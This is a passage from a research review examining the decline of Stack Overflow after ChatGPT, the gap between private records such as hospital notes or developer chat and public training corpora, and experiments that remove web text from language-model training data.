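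Burtch and colleagues then ran the same analysis on Reddit communities for the same topics and found no fall. They attribute this to people going to Reddit partly for company, which chatbots provide less well than quick answers. Their data end in March 2023, but the later study of help-seeking on Reddit mentioned earlier also found no decline. Burtch and colleagues also saw no sign of an increase in Reddit posts, which would be expected if programmers had taken their Stack Overflow questions there.

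### Which questions left

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 2.27 million questions on 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. The questions left behind became harder, whereas they should have become easier if experts had gone first.

To measure difficulty, the team focused on Python, the most common language on the site. Four trained people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The team kept the 124 that all four graded alike and used them to check an open language model's grades. The model then graded 54,600 questions, 30 for each day of the five years.

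Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites another study that found the remaining questions were longer as well as harder.

Han and colleagues also looked at how much had already been written about each subject. They sorted the Python questions into 50 topics and compared the ten most common before ChatGPT, such as loops and web scraping, with the ten least common, such as software testing and specialized databases. After ChatGPT, the share of questions about the common topics fell while the share about the rare ones rose. They found no such shift when they repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022.

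The pattern also holds across programming languages. By late November 2025, questions in the 30 languages were about 80% below the level projected from the trend before ChatGPT. The 96% fall in the monthly counts is larger partly because the trend was already downward. Questions fell faster in languages that already had more of them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found the same for languages with more code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects. Burtch and colleagues found that questions about Python and web styling fell sharply, while questions about cloud services and business software, which often depend on a company's own systems, fell much less.

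Public discussion shrank fastest in areas where models already had the most text to learn from. This complicates the simplest version of the argument about private channels. Much of the lost text probably repeated what models could already explain, which was why people stopped asking.

The size of the change in difficulty is less certain than its direction. All four graders agreed on only 38% of the questions they read, so the set used to check the model leaves out the questions that people found hard to classify. A second language model produced a similar pattern, but it could have the same biases as the first. Han and colleagues also counted the branches and loops in posted code, which requires no judgment about difficulty. By this measure, complexity across 13 programming languages was only 4.9% above its earlier trend after three years. Code complexity is not the same as question difficulty,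 but this increase looks much smaller than the rise in the share of questions classified as advanced, from 15% to 53.8%.

The evidence is also weak for their claim that the loss of easier questions was concentrated in subjects with plenty of existing data. After ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points per week for common subject tags, and the share of intermediate ones by 0.14. For rare tags the figures were 0.11 and 0.09. Only the declines for common tags were statistically significant, but rare tags cover far fewer questions and give noisier estimates, so the underlying declines could be almost the same.

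### Why the shares mislead

The number of advanced questions can collapse even as their share rises. If all questions fell by 90% while the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%, the number of advanced questions would still fall by 64%. The real counts fell further. The table below applies the Python shares to all of Stack Overflow, using the monthly totals for November 2022 and December 2025.

| Difficulty | Share before | Share after | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Change in number |
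| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

These are rough estimates. The shares that Han and colleagues report don't add up to exactly 100%, but resolving the discrepancy in favor of advanced questions only changes the fall in their number to about 83%. Difficulty may also have risen less in other languages than in Python, and the code measure gives some evidence of this. If so, the number of advanced questions fell by more than the table shows.

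A simpler check doesn't depend on the later grades. Stack Overflow received 4,166 questions in December 2025, about a quarter of the estimated number of advanced questions in November 2022. Even if all of them had been advanced, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by about 75%. The same reasoning gives a fall of at least 94% by September 2026.

Advanced questions survived at about 18 times the rate of basic ones, so the selection is strong. The change in proportions and the loss of volume do different kinds of damage. A model that learned about a new library only from recent questions might learn that the library's users seldom have simple problems. Its training data would also contain far fewer particular facts, since the 86% loss of volume is close to the seven in eight in the birthday example.

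Difficulty also differs from expertise. Han and colleagues graded questions, but most of the expertise on a forum is in the answers. The earlier question about a web service that loses its database connections every night might well count as basic or intermediate. If it disappeared from the forum, so would the engineer's warning that the obvious fix made things worse.

### Who stopped answering

Stack Overflow answers fell faster than questions in the first months after ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) compares posts from the five months before the release with posts from the five months after. Questions fell by 14%, from 674,425 to 578,115, and answers by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391. The number of questions with no answer hardly changed, so their share rose from 37% to 43%. This is a simple before-and-after comparison of different seasons, and part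 of the change comes from a decline that began before ChatGPT.

Researchers disagree about which users left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became older on average, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison forums, posts fell by about 8% among first-time writers, 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% among those with more than 100.

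Part of the disagreement may come from mixing questions with answers. Burtch and colleagues measured the accounts of people who asked questions. In the other study, experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. New members stop asking when they turn to ChatGPT, while older members stop answering because they have fewer interesting questions to choose from. That doesn't explain why posting by first-time writers held up so well in one study, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues leave the point open.

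In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) called a user a producer if at least 80% of that person's posts in the year before ChatGPT were answers, and a consumer if at least 80% were questions. Users needed at least ten posts to qualify, which excluded about 95% of users. After ChatGPT's release, producers asked about as many questions as before. Their weekly answers per person, which had started at about 3.8, dropped by about 0.22, and the trend then turned further downward.

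About 7,300 consumers had written answers before ChatGPT, but only about 3,400 did in the year after. Many of those who left had answered rarely, so their departure raised the average number of answers per person. This average therefore misleads in much the same way as the shares, since a rise in it doesn't show that individual consumers answered more.

The study ends in November 2023, when the site still received far more questions than it does now. But it is the most direct evidence that regular answerers, and not only beginners with homework problems, wrote less in public. It doesn't show that they moved that writing elsewhere.

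### From forums to chatbots

Three pieces of evidence connect the decline after 2022 to chatbots. The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, was larger than on forums whose users had less use for ChatGPT, and was largest for the programming languages that models handled best. A move to Slack or Discord would not explain these patterns well, since neither service changed much at the end of 2022.

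Evidence about individuals points the same way but is weaker. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Stack Overflow's 2023 survey to compare developers who used ChatGPT with otherwise similar developers who didn't. ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week, a relative difference of 2.7%. The survey recruited people largely through Stack Overflow, so it would have missed many who had already left. The survey has also shrunk, from 89,184 responses in 2023 to 30,903 in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which makes it a poor way to find out where former users went.

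*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11. Respondents increasingly used AI for convenience but still went to communities for complex or ambiguous questions, or when they needed an answer they could trust. That fits the rise in advanced questions. The researchers recruited partly on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so people who had given up on communities were probably underrepresented.

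The same change is visible on GitHub, outside question-and-answer sites. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers there from 2019 to 2025. In the early years, a developer who produced more code in a given quarter also tended to review and comment more on other people's projects. After mid-2022 this link weakened by about 44%. It weakened more for asking and troubleshooting than for contacts with new people. Among 237 developers who also answered a survey, the weakening coincided with when each said they had adopted AI tools.

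This is good evidence that programmers can now get more done without public help, but only indirect evidence that public discussion shrank. The link would also weaken if developers wrote more code and commented as much as before. Jiang notes that developers also talk on Slack, on Discord and by email, which the data don't cover.

When someone asks a chatbot instead of a forum, the question moves into a private channel, but usually without an expert's answer. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community objects that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair point about the millions of answers already in the archive. But taking a new problem to a chatbot doesn't prompt an engineer to write something down, as asking on the forum used to.

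Buying private records could replace only part of what public forums have lost. Chatbot logs may contain the user's problem and perhaps a report that the suggested fix failed, but seldom the advice an experienced stranger might have given.

### The older move to chat and closed groups

The claim that experts now talk mainly in Slack, Discord and invitation-only groups predates ChatGPT, and there is much less evidence for it. The forum counts cannot be used to separate the effect of such a move from the effects of stricter moderation and a growing stock of existing answers. The timing is consistent with a move to private channels, since Slack launched publicly in February 2014, a month before questions on Stack Overflow peaked, and Discord followed in 2015, but stricter moderation also began in 2014.

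The 2018 survey of software projects found that most of their chat channels were open to anyone, but it counted the channels that projects advertised, not the messages in each. It also could not include companies' internal chat. Researchers later collected two billion messages from public Discord servers, but much of Discord has nothing to do with expert work, and the collection doesn't show how many of those messages would otherwise have appeared on a forum.

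Interviews, like the one about EleutherAI's server, add examples but no counts. Programmers often complain that a project's know-how is on Discord, where search engines can't find it. These complaints make it likely that some knowledge has become harder to reach, but they come from people who looked for an answer and failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

The evidence on smaller closed groups is mostly journalism. In 2025, Semafor reported on private group chats among prominent American technology investors and commentators. Such reporting can show that influential people argue in private, but not how much they would have said in public without the groups. Political argument among investors is also very different from an engineer's account of an outage.

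Outside software, private groups may not have replaced public discussion. A migration requires the same people to have discussed the same sort of thing in public before. Doctors who discuss a case in a messaging group might once have discussed it in a corridor, since confidentiality discourages them from posting it on an open forum. In that case nothing has left the public web, and the group may even have created a written record where there was none. A scientist who leaves X for Bluesky hasn't gone private, since both are public social networks.

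There is some evidence that chatbots have affected public knowledge in other fields. Kim and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia in which views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the subject. Stack Overflow also lost most where the model was already a good substitute. The Wikipedia research is again about chatbots, so we can infer little from it about closed groups of professionals.

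To measure the older migration, a researcher would need to follow the same people across both kinds of channel. For example, a company could count its engineers' public answers before and after it introduced Slack, and compare the change with that at companies that introduced it later. Public records alone aren't enough, because a forum's data look the same whether an engineer who stops posting has moved to Slack, started asking a chatbot, changed jobs or lost interest.

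### Machine-written text on the sites that remain

Text that stays public isn't always written by the people who post it. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers generated by it, and many related sites announced similar rules. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for signs of machine-written text in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites from 2019 to March 2024. The sites cover subjects from role-playing games to blockchain software. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have swamped the rest.

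Liu used a list of 56 words that earlier studies had found language models overuse, including "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, these words together were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. Among Liu's 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words that had been equally common before, the largest rise was about 7%.

The change varied widely across sites. Liu sorted the sites by how often people had edited pre-ChatGPT answers within 30 days of posting them. The listed words rose by about 29% relative to comparable ordinary words on the least edited third of sites, but didn't rise on the most edited third. Many of the sites with large increases were small forums for particular products and technologies, such as the online-store software Magento.

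The share of machine-written answers needed to produce this 14% rise depends on how much more often machines use these words than people do. If they use them five times as often, 3.5% of answers would be enough, and if they use them twice as often, it would take 14%. People may also have picked up the words from reading chatbots. Liu had no data on who used a model and hadn't planned the comparison by editing, which emerged from a test of 15 characteristics. The result held up in several checks, but "ensure" alone accounts for a good part of it.

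Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer about 54,600 Stack Overflow questions and measured how closely users' answers resembled its own. Consumers' answers became more like GPT-3.5's as soon as ChatGPT was available, while producers' answers barely changed. The share of consumers' answers that were accepted then fell, while the producers' share rose. Similar wording is weak evidence that any one answer came from a model, but a jump at that date in only one group is hard to explain without model use.

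Counts of public posts may therefore understate how much human discussion has gone. The problem could be worst on small technical forums, which should be valuable to a model because their subjects get little coverage elsewhere. If an earlier model wrote the answers there, a new model trained on them learns the earlier model's claims, including the mistaken ones. It is unknown whether those answers are less accurate, because Liu measured vocabulary, not correctness.

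### The first two links

The argument starts with the claim that discussion moved from public forums to private channels. It is well established that new public questions and answers on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared, and that ChatGPT caused part of the early fall. Chatbots probably also caused most of the later fall. It is plausible that experts carried on the same discussions in workplace chat and closed groups, but no study here measures this. Reddit did not show a fall, which is a reason not to assume that every public forum declined as Stack Overflow did.

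The second link in the argument was that the discussion that moved differs from the discussion that stayed. Python questions clearly differ in difficulty and subject, and the ones that stayed public are more often hard and unusual. Public text has therefore not become mainly beginners' talk in proportion, but there was reason to worry about the number of expert exchanges.

These studies don't show whether failure knowledge and practitioner norms left public forums, because none of them sorted posts by whether they reported a failure, warned against a common practice or explained what colleagues consider acceptable. A question's difficulty doesn't reveal this either, since an advanced question can be about a technique that works and a basic one can lead to an account of an expensive mistake. Forum posts could be sorted this way, but they would still show only what people write in public. To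 find out whether people are franker about failure in private, researchers have to read what they write there.

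## Comparing private records with public corpora

The most direct way to find out what a public corpus lacks is to list what is common in some private records and count how often the same things appear in the corpus. If they are common there too, the corpus is probably a fair sample of that kind of knowledge, even if it is small. This method requires private text that researchers may read and knowledge specific enough to search for, and medical shorthand meets both conditions.

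### Shorthand in hospital notes

A doctor short of time may write "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", meaning that the patient has no fever and measures such as pulse and blood pressure are steady. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) examines where language models could have learned such terms, given that most never train on patient records.

The researchers began with 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a research collection. Doctors write these notes when a patient leaves hospital. The researchers used software to pick out short strings that looked like abbreviations and drop common English words. They then chose 100 terms that ranged from rare to very common in the notes, and took each term's meaning from the notes.

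A text search alone can't count these terms accurately in a public corpus, because "CA" can mean California even in a document that mentions cancer. The team counted the documents that contained both an abbreviation and its full meaning, used GPT-4o to check up to 500 of them, and multiplied the count by the share in which the abbreviation had its medical meaning. For example, if 10,000 documents contained both and the abbreviation had its medical meaning in 100 of the 500 checked, the estimate would be 2,000. Writers don't always spell out an abbreviation, so the team made a second estimate from all documents containing the abbreviation and kept the larger of the two.

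They did this for three open corpora. Dolma has 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), RedPajama 1.2 trillion and C4 0.15 trillion. These are ten of the terms:

| Term | Meaning | Occurrences in notes | Dolma documents | C4 documents | RedPajama documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRN | as needed | 1,043,282 | 91,284 | 31,815 | 40,474 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 | 193 | 216 |
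| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 | 44,439 | 49,898 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 20,231 | 594 | 44 | 154 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BK | below knee | 3,661 | 1,251 | 352 | 593 |
| DLP | dyslipidemia | 2,821 | 486 | 28 | 220 |
| GynHx | gynecological history | 2,452 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 | 29,267 | 82,529 |

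The notes column counts every occurrence of a term in MIMIC-IV's discharge notes, while the other columns count documents, so a ratio between them would be meaningless. But we can still compare how the terms rank in each column. AVSS is about six times as common as GBM in the notes, while Dolma has about 12 documents that explain or use AVSS and about 204,000 that do so for GBM.

Across all 100 terms, the rank correlation between the notes and Dolma was 0.15 (p = 0.13). A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. This result is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.34, so there may be a weak relationship but not a strong one.

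The result also depends on which terms the team chose. The ten terms in the table give a correlation of 0.19, but removing GBM would raise it to 0.63. A single term has much less influence in a set of 100. Still, the team picked the terms for their range of frequencies, so the correlation of 0.15 may not hold for medical shorthand in general.

Glioblastoma probably leads online because many researchers study this brain cancer. AVSS and EOMI stand for normal findings, which doctors have to record for the colleague who sees the patient next. Such findings are therefore common in the notes, but few people would publish a web page about them. This resembles the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme found in ordinary web text.

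In these cases the corpus lacks a way of writing, though it may cover the underlying medicine well. Plenty of public pages explain what a fever is and why stable vital signs are reassuring. A model that hasn't learned "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) could still misread a note, even if its training data covered all the medicine in it.

The notes also come only from intensive care at a single hospital. Some of the shorthand may be local, in which case a model would gain little from it elsewhere. And hospital notes were never on the public web, so the comparison shows a gap between private and public text but can't show that expert discussion moved from one to the other.

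### Where the public explanations come from

Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the Dolma documents containing each term by type of source. For the 100 terms, a median of 2% of the documents came from clinician forums and 33% from research papers. For the terms in an older test set, the figures were 1% and 46%.

The shares behind these medians vary widely by term. Research papers made up 96% of the documents for DLP, while medical encyclopedias and dictionaries made up 47% for EOMI. Patient forums made up 61% for "Abx" (antibiotics), and clinician forums reached 17% for "pna" (pneumonia). If a developer dropped patient forums from a corpus because they seemed unreliable, a model trained on it might learn much less about a few common abbreviations.

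The small share from clinician forums may mean that doctors talk to one another in private channels that crawlers can't reach, that they write less on forums than researchers write in journals, or that the forums block crawlers. The sorting can't distinguish between these explanations.

When clinicians publish little on a subject, other writers can dominate it. Jia and colleagues, also using Dolma, looked for documents about 12 debunked or disputed medical claims. Of the documents that took a side, 61% supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. Support for disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very little came from clinician forums or research papers.

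The team tested three models with open training data, and none of them denied either claim. Across the 12 claims, the share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of supporting documents, as the theory of selection bias would suggest. But the correlation was only 0.28, which is weak evidence with so few claims. The team had no record of what doctors say about fluoride in private, so we don't know whether those discussions would have changed the balance.

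### Rare terms and what models know

Jia and colleagues studied the link between frequency and accuracy mainly on the older test set, which contains 5,887 snippets from clinical notes in several specialties. Each snippet contains one of 59 acronyms, and the model has to give the meaning that fits. The number of public documents that explained a meaning correlated with how often models got it right, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 depending on the model and corpus.

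This is consistent with models learning shorthand from public documents, but doesn't prove it. If they do, a model's accuracy should correlate most strongly with term counts from its own training data. But the smallest LLaMA model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with counts from RedPajama, a reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA models, and about 0.64 with counts from Dolma and C4. The RedPajama counts were rougher because its search index went offline during the study, and terms that are common in one corpus tend to be common in the others. So the correlation may partly reflect how widely people use a term or how easy it is to guess.

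Larger models also learned rarer terms from much the same text. Here are the scores on the 100 terms from the discharge notes:

| Model | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 54% |
| LLaMA 13B | 55% |
| LLaMA 33B | 66% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

The number in each LLaMA model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights. In the older test set, the acronym "AMA" sometimes means "advanced maternal age", a use the team estimated to occur in 844 documents. The two smaller LLaMA models never got it right, while the 33B model did 77% of the time and the 65B model 94%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the amount of public text is not what limits models on most clinical jargon, since a large model can learn a term from a few examples.

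The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, strengthens that conclusion. The model scored 96% and was the only one tested that knew AVSS. A term's rarity in public text therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning it, and this test leaves almost no room to find a gap in today's stronger models. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the training data, so the reason for the score is unknown. The model could have learned from a handful of public pages, a much larger crawl, or text that Dolma doesn't contain. It was also one of three models that graded the answers, but the graders disagreed on only 4.6% of them, and the researchers settled those by hand.

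Models further trained on hospital notes can do well on terms from patient records, but training on other medical text doesn't always help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. The general model scored 76.1% at choosing the right definition of a patient-record term from five options, and the medical model scored 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. At judging whether a term was jargon, they scored 58.8% and 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

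The medical model was also more overconfident on both tasks. On the second task, it got 368 items wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it mistook an ordinary term for jargon. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, so it doesn't show that medical fine-tuning usually harms calibration. But a developer who adds specialist text to fill a gap would have to check the model's confidence as well as its score.

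### Developer chat and Stack Overflow

Programmers' chat is easier to compare with public text because Stack Overflow covers many of the same subjects. *Exploratory Study of Slack Q&A Chats as a Mining Source* (Chatterjee, Damevski and colleagues, 2019) compared 23,893 Slack conversations about four programming languages with 825,294 Stack Overflow posts.

The Slack groups were open to anyone who joined, but the researchers still had to ask the administrators for access. They then downloaded the channels every day for 489 days, because Slack's free plan kept only the latest 10,000 messages and older ones could disappear before anyone copied them.

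The study found mostly the same kinds of information on Slack and Stack Overflow, but less of it in each Slack conversation. Stack Overflow posts were longer and contained more code, while Slack conversations mentioned more programming interfaces, the commands through which one piece of software uses another. In a sample of 400 Slack conversations, software design was the most common kind of information. In 38.5% of the sample, several people worked on an answer together, criticizing and improving one another's suggestions.

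The researchers matched the two collections by topic so that differences in subject wouldn't distort the comparison. That makes sense for comparing form, but it means the study could not have found a subject that programmers discuss only in chat.

It offers one rough measure of failure, the share of code samples that participants described as faulty or poor. That share averaged 21.2% per Stack Overflow post and 9.4% per Slack conversation. We might expect the higher share in Slack if programmers saved their failures for chat. But the difference may come from the format, since people often start a Stack Overflow thread by pasting code that doesn't work. The measure also leaves out failures that people describe in words, such as the engineer's warning about the obvious fix.

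*A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* sorted 749 conversations from eight communities by subject. The largest groups were how to use a programming interface (29.4%), errors (11.6%) and background information (8.4%). The categories extended a scheme for Stack Overflow questions, and nearly all the conversations fitted them, which suggests that people discuss similar subjects on both platforms. But the scheme has no category for warnings about what went wrong elsewhere, or for what colleagues would think of a piece of work, so the percentages don't measure how common either is.

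Chat does contain many unresolved problems. About 16% of the sampled Slack conversations had no answer, and in about half nobody indicated that an answer had worked. On Gitter, 24% of the 749 conversations got no reply. In *An Empirical Study of Developer Discussions in the Gitter Platform*, Ehsan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) examined 709 chat rooms and found 708,294 messages that started a discussion and 420,857 that got no response (37% of the two combined). They read 384 of the discussions and judged that more than 80% had reached a solution. These figures suggest that about half of all opening messages led to a solution, though some of the messages without a response may not have been questions.

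Stack Overflow is not obviously different, since 37% of its questions also had no answer in the months before ChatGPT's release. An unanswered question by itself also adds little knowledge about what fails, because it shows that someone was stuck but not which fixes made things worse.

Work on Discord is newer and hasn't settled much. Subash, Kumar and colleagues (2022) released 28,712 programming conversations in *DISCO* and used software to list the main topics in each channel. *Using Discord Conversations as Program Comprehension Aid* (Raglianti, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) describes conversations about language features, design patterns, code review and bug fixing. Programmers also discuss all these subjects on public sites.

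The larger problem is that these conversations were open to strangers. Someone who asks a question in a Slack group with thousands of members may be no franker than on a forum. The studies compare chat with question-and-answer sites, and the effect of privacy could be quite different from the effect of chat.

Studies of truly closed chat are rare and small. *A comparative study and analysis of developer communications on Slack and Gitter* (Parra, Alahmadi and colleagues, 2022) summarizes one by Stray and colleagues from 2019, which followed 30 developers at a large software company. About half of 500 Slack messages concerned problem solving, and very little of the talk was social. The developers complained that too much of the conversation happened in private messages, so even an archive of a company's shared channels might miss some of the discussion.

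### Opinions and practitioner norms

Chat differs most clearly from Stack Overflow in how much opinion it contains. Chatterjee and colleagues noticed programmers on Slack comparing tools and debating best practice, which Stack Overflow's rules don't allow. In *Automatic Extraction of Opinion-based Q&A from Online Developer Chats*, Chatterjee, Damevski and Pollock (2021) then found that 81 of 400 Slack conversations (20%) opened with a request for an opinion.

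A programmer with about ten million records asked which of two database tools to use. Someone answered that one was faster, but that the other made more sense if deadlines mattered more than speed, because it belonged to a framework the programmer already used. Advice like this depends on the person's situation, and a manual for either tool probably wouldn't include it.

The three researchers contrast the 20% with earlier studies in which requests for opinions made up 1.6% of sentences in developers' emails and 1.1% in public issue reports, where users and developers record bugs. The comparison overstates the difference because the 20% is a share of conversations, not sentences. The Gitter conversations averaged about ten messages. If the Slack ones were similar, the 81 opening questions would be about 2% of messages, close to the email figure. The true rate could be higher, since people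 also ask for opinions later in a conversation.

Public text also contains many unsolicited opinions. In the study of issue reports, between 14% and 20% of sentences evaluated some aspect of the software. Stack Overflow is unusually strict, and one user quoted in *GitHub Discussions* (2021), a study of GitHub's public forum feature, called the site "literally antidiscussion". Opinions are scarce on Stack Overflow because its rules exclude them, so their scarcity is not evidence that experts took them elsewhere.

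These studies provide very little evidence about practitioner norms. Their closest measure is requests for opinions, but it is a rough one. Preferring one database tool to another is different from believing that a colleague who skipped a backup has acted unprofessionally. None of the researchers listed a field's norms from private discussion and then checked whether public text contains them.

Shorthand suits this method because software can search for a fixed string such as "AVSS". Norms are harder to find because people word them in many ways or only imply them, as when a reviewer asks, "did you test this on a copy first?" To repeat the hospital study for norms, researchers would need a company's permission to read its chat, practitioners to confirm which norms the messages reflected, and a way to recognize the same norm in different words across billions of public documents.

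## Training experiments that take text away

To measure what a model loses without some kind of text, researchers train one model with the text and an otherwise identical model without it, then give both the same tests. A corpus comparison can show that the text is scarce, but not how its absence affects a model.

### Removing the sites that block AI crawlers

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for websites that block AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file when it crawls the site, so the archive still holds pages from many sites that later blocked AI crawlers. The team checked each site's file as of January 2025 and removed all pages from sites that by then blocked crawlers such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. This removed 8%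 of the corpus's tokens, mainly from news, science and health sites.

The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using 100 billion tokens each time. Keeping the token count equal separates the effect of losing a kind of text from the effect of having less text.

On ten tests of general knowledge and language, the model trained on the blocked sites averaged 42.5% and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from one test, mostly of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% and the first model scored 52.2%. Removing news sites seems unlikely to improve that skill. Without that test, the first model averages 41.4% and the second 41.1%. Both differences in average score are about the size of the noise.

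Models this small also have little knowledge to lose. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, both models scored 32.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The experiment is good evidence against a large general loss, but it could easily miss gaps that would show in a more capable model.

Next, the team removed 1,158 news publishers from the reduced corpus, which took out about another 4% of its tokens. The average on the ten tests was 42.6%. Scores on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time didn't fall either.

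A more specific test used 1,000 four-option questions about New York Times articles. The model trained on text from the blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the model trained without it answered 27.5% correctly. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model, answered 89.8% correctly without being given the articles, so the small models missed most of the questions a larger model can answer.

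### Where the blocked text mattered

The model trained without the blocked sites was, however, worse at facts from tables, lists and databases, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common on the mathematics, science and medical sites that block crawlers, and that training on newspapers helps a model resist false claims.

They looked at medicine more closely in a second experiment, which put text back instead of taking it out. They trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, then continued for another 100 billion tokens with different groups of blocked sites restored. These are the percentages of correct answers:

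| Test | Nothing restored | News restored | Medical restored | Mathematics and science restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent news | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Biomedical research | 61.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Health and science claims | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| School and college science | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

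Restoring the medical sites raised the score by 1.6 points on biomedical research and by 2.4 on health and science claims. Other entries in the same rows moved by 1.1 points or less, so the medical gains were larger, though not by much. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the biomedical score was slightly lower with the medical sites restored (57.0%) than without them (57.4%).

Medicine may stand out because the team restored more medical text. The nine medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the ten news sites and 1.4 billion for the six mathematics and science sites. The medical sites are also a poor proxy for what doctors tell one another. They include WebMD and Healthline, which write for patients, and the journals of the American Medical Association.

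The mathematics and science group is closer to expert discussion, since it contains Stack Exchange and a mathematics help forum. Restoring it made no difference on a test of school and college science, but that test comes from 28 textbooks, and the model already got 90% right without the forums. Fan and colleagues say their models were too small for a reliable test of mathematical and scientific reasoning, where answers on a forum might help most.

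### Why private discussion may be a harder case

Fan and colleagues think removing news had so little effect partly because other sites republish it. To check, they searched both corpora for 50-token passages that also appear on three of the blocked sites.

| Blocked site | Documents with a match before removal | Documents with a match after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
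| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Most of the overlap with the New York Times remained after its site was removed, and many of the remaining passages came from articles copied onto blogs and other pages. Medical Xpress often carries press releases and agency reports that also appear elsewhere. The remaining matches with Stack Exchange were mostly passages its users had quoted from other places, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", rather than republished forum posts.

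Even public expert discussion has few copies elsewhere, and a message in a company's workspace normally has none on the open web. The facts in that message may still appear in a manual or a later blog post, but they may not be copied widely enough, as news is, for a model to learn them without the original.

Crawler blocks also select text differently from a move to private channels. A newspaper that blocks crawlers removes its accurate and inaccurate articles alike. The mix of topics in the corpus hardly changed, apart from a fall in news and science and a rise in personal blogs. In Meng's formula, the correlation between what a page reports and whether it stays in the corpus was probably small. If engineers take their failures to private chat and leave their successes on forums, both that correlation and the resulting error could be much larger.

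### Deleting every document that supports a fact

An older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), removed facts along with all their copies. The team first counted how many training documents supported the answer to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. These counts are rough. Of 300 such documents the team read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

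BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when ten training documents supported the answer and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could see the background text did best on the rarest ones.

This pattern helps explain why blocking crawlers made so little difference. If accuracy rises evenly, by about 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents, then losing 8% of the documents behind every fact would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points, too little for most tests to detect. Losing 90% would lower it by about 10 points. These estimates are rough because they treat a correlation in one 2022 model as causal.

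To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that supported the answers to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, because many pages mention the people and places in popular trivia. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, so they compared the two models only on the questions whose documents had been deleted.

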